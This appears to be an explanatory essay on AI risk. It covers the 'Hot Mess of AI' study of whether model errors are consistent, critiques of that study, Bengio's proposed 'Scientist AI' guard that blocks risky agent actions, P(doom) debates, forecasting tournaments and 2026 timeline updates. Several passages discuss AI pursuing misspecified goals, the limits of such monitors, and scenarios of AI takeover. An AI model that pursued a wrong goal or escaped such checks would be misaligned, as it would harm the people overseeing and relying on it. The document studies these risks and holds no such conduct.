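Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from failures. They asked whether AI systems go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of the answers around their average. The researchers called variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". For coding tasks they gave a program 1 for each test it passed and 0 for each test it failed. Three imaginary models attempting a task with ten tests might score as follows:

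| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same nine tests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Passes each test 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Chinese Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questionnaires about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also much less consistent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the result.

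Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

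A LessWrong member posting as RobertM thought this conclusion unjustified. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is only a proportion. A model with almost no error can score close to 100%, and one that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. The table shows how this can mislead. A model that improves from passing each test half the time to 90% of the time becomes far more useful, but its "incoherence" rises from 50% to 90%.

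In a reply, the team behind *The Hot Mess of AI* accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had studied, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The abstract in the conference listing still uses "incoherence", which the revised paper replaces with "error-incoherence".

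*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. For instance, a model may reason at length because it is stuck, and then guess. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but holds that the single number mixes problems with different causes and remedies.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Each task with a bias score had a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training had aimed at much the same thing. A wrong goal therefore had little chance to appear. They wrote that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting errors could dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. The experiments don't test this possibility, which Yudkowsky illustrated with an AI that learns to make people smile.

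*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, so their results can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's one-letter answers about many outcomes fit a single ranking. Hägele and colleagues checked whether repeated attempts at one task fail in the same way, and found that the failures varied most in long attempts. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still fail unpredictably at the thirtieth step of a programming task.

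Correcting errors would help an AI pursue a goal consistently. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. An agent that has already deleted a file can't average over several attempts, but it can check its work, and AI companies put great effort into making agents finish long tasks reliably. That effort reduces total error, whether it comes from bias or variance. The models in both papers are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

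Yudkowsky's forecast therefore looks partly right. Larger models weigh outcomes more consistently and combine values with probabilities more accurately, at least in their answers. There is much less evidence that they use these values to decide what to do.

### Roles and written characters

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep the utility function but change its contents. They trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, built from US census profiles, and this reduced its political bias. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already rejected that approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argued that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. Someone deciding whether to care for a sick parent or take a job abroad may have no common scale for comparing the two, and it is not irrational to leave them unranked. They also denied that a rational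 machine has to maximise expected utility. In their view, an AI should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on. Similarly, a good accountant follows professional standards and won't falsify the books because a client would prefer it.

Standards of this kind are easier to write for accountants, who have debated theirs for centuries, than for machines that can do almost any office job. AI companies have nevertheless begun to write descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. If a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, a customer can't overrule the shop, and neither can overrule OpenAI's rules.

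Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies mainly on Claude's judgement, but adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These limit Claude's actions and don't give it outcomes to bring about. A maximiser that wanted as few such weapons as possible might help to build one to prevent two, and the constitution rules this out. A prohibition that nothing can outweigh also conflicts with the continuity axiom. Shah's trick would still produce a utility function for a model that followed the constitution perfectly, but the constitution would explain the model's behaviour better.

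### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would remove the goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but doesn't act to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to give the probability of an answer. The system would weigh the theories by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short ones, so that it stays uncertain when several theories fit. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

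The proposal is closer to Jaynes's robot, which also only reasons, than to Bostrom's agent. Bengio and colleagues suggested using the Scientist AI to guard other systems. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and two theories remain. Under the first, which has a credence of 90%, the action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. Under the second, which has a credence of 10%, the chance is 20%. The average weighted by credence is about 2.1%, so a guard that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action, even though the risk is well below that limit under the more credible theory.

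People still have to choose the 1% threshold and define serious harm. The guard also needs a theory that predicts the danger, and as MIRI's researchers had argued, a reasoner smaller than the world can't be sure of having one. A machine with no goals of its own can also become part of an agent if someone asks it which action would probably make the most money, carries out its answer, reports the result and asks again.

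## Putting numbers on AI catastrophe, 2020 to 2026

Bengio's guard would need a probability of serious harm for each action an AI proposes. People who worry about AI have long estimated such a probability for the technology as a whole, which they call P(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s. It became widely known in 2023. Yudkowsky's figure is about 95–100%, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is about 10–20%. The investor Marc Andreessen says 0%, which would receive an infinite penalty under Yudkowsky's logarithmic score if he turned out to be wrong.

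In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. Other people estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe and multiply the results. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used for the period up to 2070. He gave 65% to people being able to build AI that can plan and seek power, 80% to strong incentives to use it, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of these systems seeking power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them to get a chance of about 14% that all four happen.

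### The case for stating odds

Scott Alexander defended such numbers with a story, which Vaden Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. NASA tells the President that a flying saucer will land in the western United States within a day. The President has no statistics about alien landings, but he would probably alert the military and not the banana plantations. Alexander inferred that the President must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. On this view, anyone who has to act already relies on odds, and may as well state them so that other people can dispute them.

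A decision reveals less than a stated probability, though. Suppose an alert costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage in an attack. If the President orders the alert, his credence in an attack is presumably above 1%, but it could be 2% or 90%.

Bayesians also argue that forecasters can earn trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, predicted world events better than CIA analysts with access to secret information, and that they tended to do well again in later rounds. One of the best, Tim Minto, revised his forecasts hundreds of times without using Bayes' theorem. His success is evidence for stating odds and changing them often, but it is little evidence that reasoning must follow Bayes' rule.

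Stating a number can also expose a mistake. Carlsmith noticed that many people become much more worried whenever a better AI comes out. Your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If your credence in disaster is 5%, but you are 80% sure that the next model will raise it to 20%, it should already be at least 16%. Friedman and Shimony used the same rule against maximum entropy in 1971.

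### Popper's followers on P(doom)

Masrani works on Bayesian methods in machine learning and thinks well of them when there is data to use, but he objects to probabilities that no count or simulation constrains. Ord had started from what he took to be the view of experts, that AI had roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagined a rival expert who had also surveyed the literature and put the chance at 0.00001%, and an audience member who shouted that it was a thousand times greater than one half. He thought that nobody learns anything from such an exchange, because people can defend any number this way. The rules of probability exclude the audience member's figure, since a probability can't exceed one, but they can't determine which of the other two is right.

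Masrani would rather make decisions by thinking up options and criticising them until one is left. The President would immediately rule out alerting the banana plantations, because that would accomplish nothing, and then ask his advisers what might go wrong if he alerted the military. Masrani treats an expected utility calculation as one more kind of criticism, which works well when the options are clear and the situation repeats, as in Go. His method is better at producing new options. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested part-time work or a leave of absence instead of comparing quitting with staying.

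Masrani's method is less helpful once the options have been proposed. Someone who says that alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing is judging that the aliens probably haven't come for bananas. If two plans survive criticism, Masrani advises criticising them further until only one does, but the President has only a day. The disagreement had little effect on Masrani's priorities. He thought that Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised his first decision, to do nothing about AI.

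Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, defended these views against a Bayesian in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). They draw heavily on David Deutsch, whom Popper's followers had quoted on LessWrong. Deutsch's *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science* compares the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun with the statement that it doesn't. Only the theory explains anything, so if it has an amount q of whatever scientists are looking for, its denial has none. If q were a probability, the denial would have 1 − q. Deutsch concludes that scientists aren't looking for high probabilities.

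A Bayesian can accept this, since a claim that explains nothing can still be very likely. "AI will kill everyone by 2100" isn't an explanatory theory, so the argument hardly applies to it. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2016) also removes credences from the testing of theories. He uses his method to defend many worlds, the same interpretation of quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky had used to argue that Bayes was better than the rules of science.

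Deutsch's distinction between prediction and prophecy, which he discusses in Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, is more relevant to P(doom). Popper had argued that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it. Whether AI destroys us depends partly on what people discover about controlling it. In a 2025 talk, Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, accused Bostrom, Yudkowsky and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, of prophecy. He said that they and the people who want to speed up AI all simply assume that AI will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning.

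Popper's argument is sound, but people can forecast some things about a discovery without knowing what it will be. A drug company can't say which molecule will cure a disease, yet it can estimate from experience how many of its trials will fail. Popper's argument also counts against optimists, since nobody can know that researchers will learn to control AI in time.

### Should governments use the numbers?

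In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They largely agreed with Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is fine in principle. But they objected to governments acting on the existing estimates, because a government that restricts what people may build owes them an explanation based on more than a strong feeling.

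An insurer can base an estimate on past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor found no comparable reference class for extinction by AI, because we can't learn from past animal extinctions or industrial revolutions whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid should hit by counting thousands of small impacts and applying physics, but nobody has a tested model like that for AI. A forecaster could still appeal to a good record, but a record of predicting elections well wouldn't make us believe a forecast that aliens will land within a year.

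They added that a forecaster's record can't reveal whether they exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the logarithmic score needs about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The number is this high partly because the two forecast different events, few of which are unlikely. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a probability below 1%. It is therefore possible to detect exaggeration of small risks, but a harder problem is that skill with ordinary rare events might not carry over to human extinction.

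Jaynes's method for assigning probabilities without data, the principle of indifference, gives no stable answer here. *What are the odds?* (2025) considers a disaster that happens only if four safeguards all fail. Someone with no relevant information might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes the risk 6.25%. But if one safeguard could succeed in either of two equally likely ways, and one of those ways is impossible when AI has the wrong goals, then with such an AI its chance of failing rises to 75% and the total risk to 9.375%. The estimate changes only because the person has divided the possibilities more finely. A LessWrong post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, whose author is not against Bayesianism, argues that a P(doom) of 15% differs in kind from a bridge's chance of collapse. If that is right, Jaynes's hope that the same information determines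 a single probability fails in the case that AI safety writers care about most.

The Bayesian replies varied in quality. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesianism, but the criticism didn't apply, since he and Narayanan had accepted credences in principle. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued more convincingly that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement scenarios and verbal descriptions. That is true of forecasts that can be checked soon, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favoured.

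One of their own readers found the real weakness in their argument. They had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They could answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify it, but this is a principle about liberty, and people who think everyone might die may not accept it.

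### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to get better estimates. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2100 for being right about extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, and gave prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI:

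| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among the fifth of each group who best predicted others' answers | 0.088% | 0.24% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either the specialists or the superforecasters. Hanson would have said that honest Bayesians with a common prior couldn't have gone on disagreeing like this. The groups' different backgrounds may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

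The wording of the question can matter even more. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) highlighted a survey of the public in which asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered estimates by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on people who think about probabilities for a living, but it would have to be far smaller to leave a figure like 0.38% roughly unchanged.

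The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of eight, but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later scored 38 questions whose answers were known. Four concerned AI, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

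| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress was faster than both groups expected. The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios by Bayes' rule would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that. Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a program that extended current trends. Both groups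 were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Answers to the tournament's final survey suggest why. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who accepted that AI was coming sooner would therefore still give a much lower probability than the specialists. Much of their disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, which no benchmark score tests. The lack of correlation is a good reason not to dismiss AI risk just because superforecasters gave it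 a low number, but it doesn't show whether 3% is nearer the truth than 0.3% or 30%.

Newer results are similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Deutsch could fairly cite this as a case where people failed to foresee the growth of knowledge. But most forecasters were right that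 AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total output.

### Two positions in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes revised forecasts every few months. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts "haven't changed much" and that they felt somewhat more confident.

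Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a great deal in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4%. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a range of 35–65% for the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and want the industry to pause or slow its most advanced work.

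The forecasters' methods give different dates for the AI researcher. Keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate, a way of applying Bayes' rule, gives a median of February 2027. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Gelman and Shalizi would take a result with a probability below 4% as a reason to doubt the model. The forecasters looked for faults in it, without reaching strong conclusions, and didn't rely on it alone, so in practice they reasoned more like Karnofsky's cluster thinkers than like Jaynes's robot.

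A range as wide as 35–65% can still be enough to act on. If a pause is justified whenever the chance is above 10%, it is justified anywhere in that range. The forecast is weaker in that its biggest single influence was one report, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates closer, and by Carlsmith's rule nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next one. Three revisions would move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only slight evidence that the forecasters react too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, thought AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that many other people remained sceptical.

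On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out its views without giving a probability of catastrophe. They built on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find new drugs very fast while clinical trials still take years. They would study how to make the trials faster, and they want society to become better at withstanding AI's harms, however likely those harms are.

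This argument is strongest for the wider economy, where the lack of large effects so far supports it. It is weaker for the danger that worries the AI Futures Project, because a company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for a regulator or a hospital. Kapoor and colleagues propose to measure how far AI has come in doing AI research. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote papers on open-ended questions in the field, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If reviewers are still rejecting the papers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will look badly wrong.
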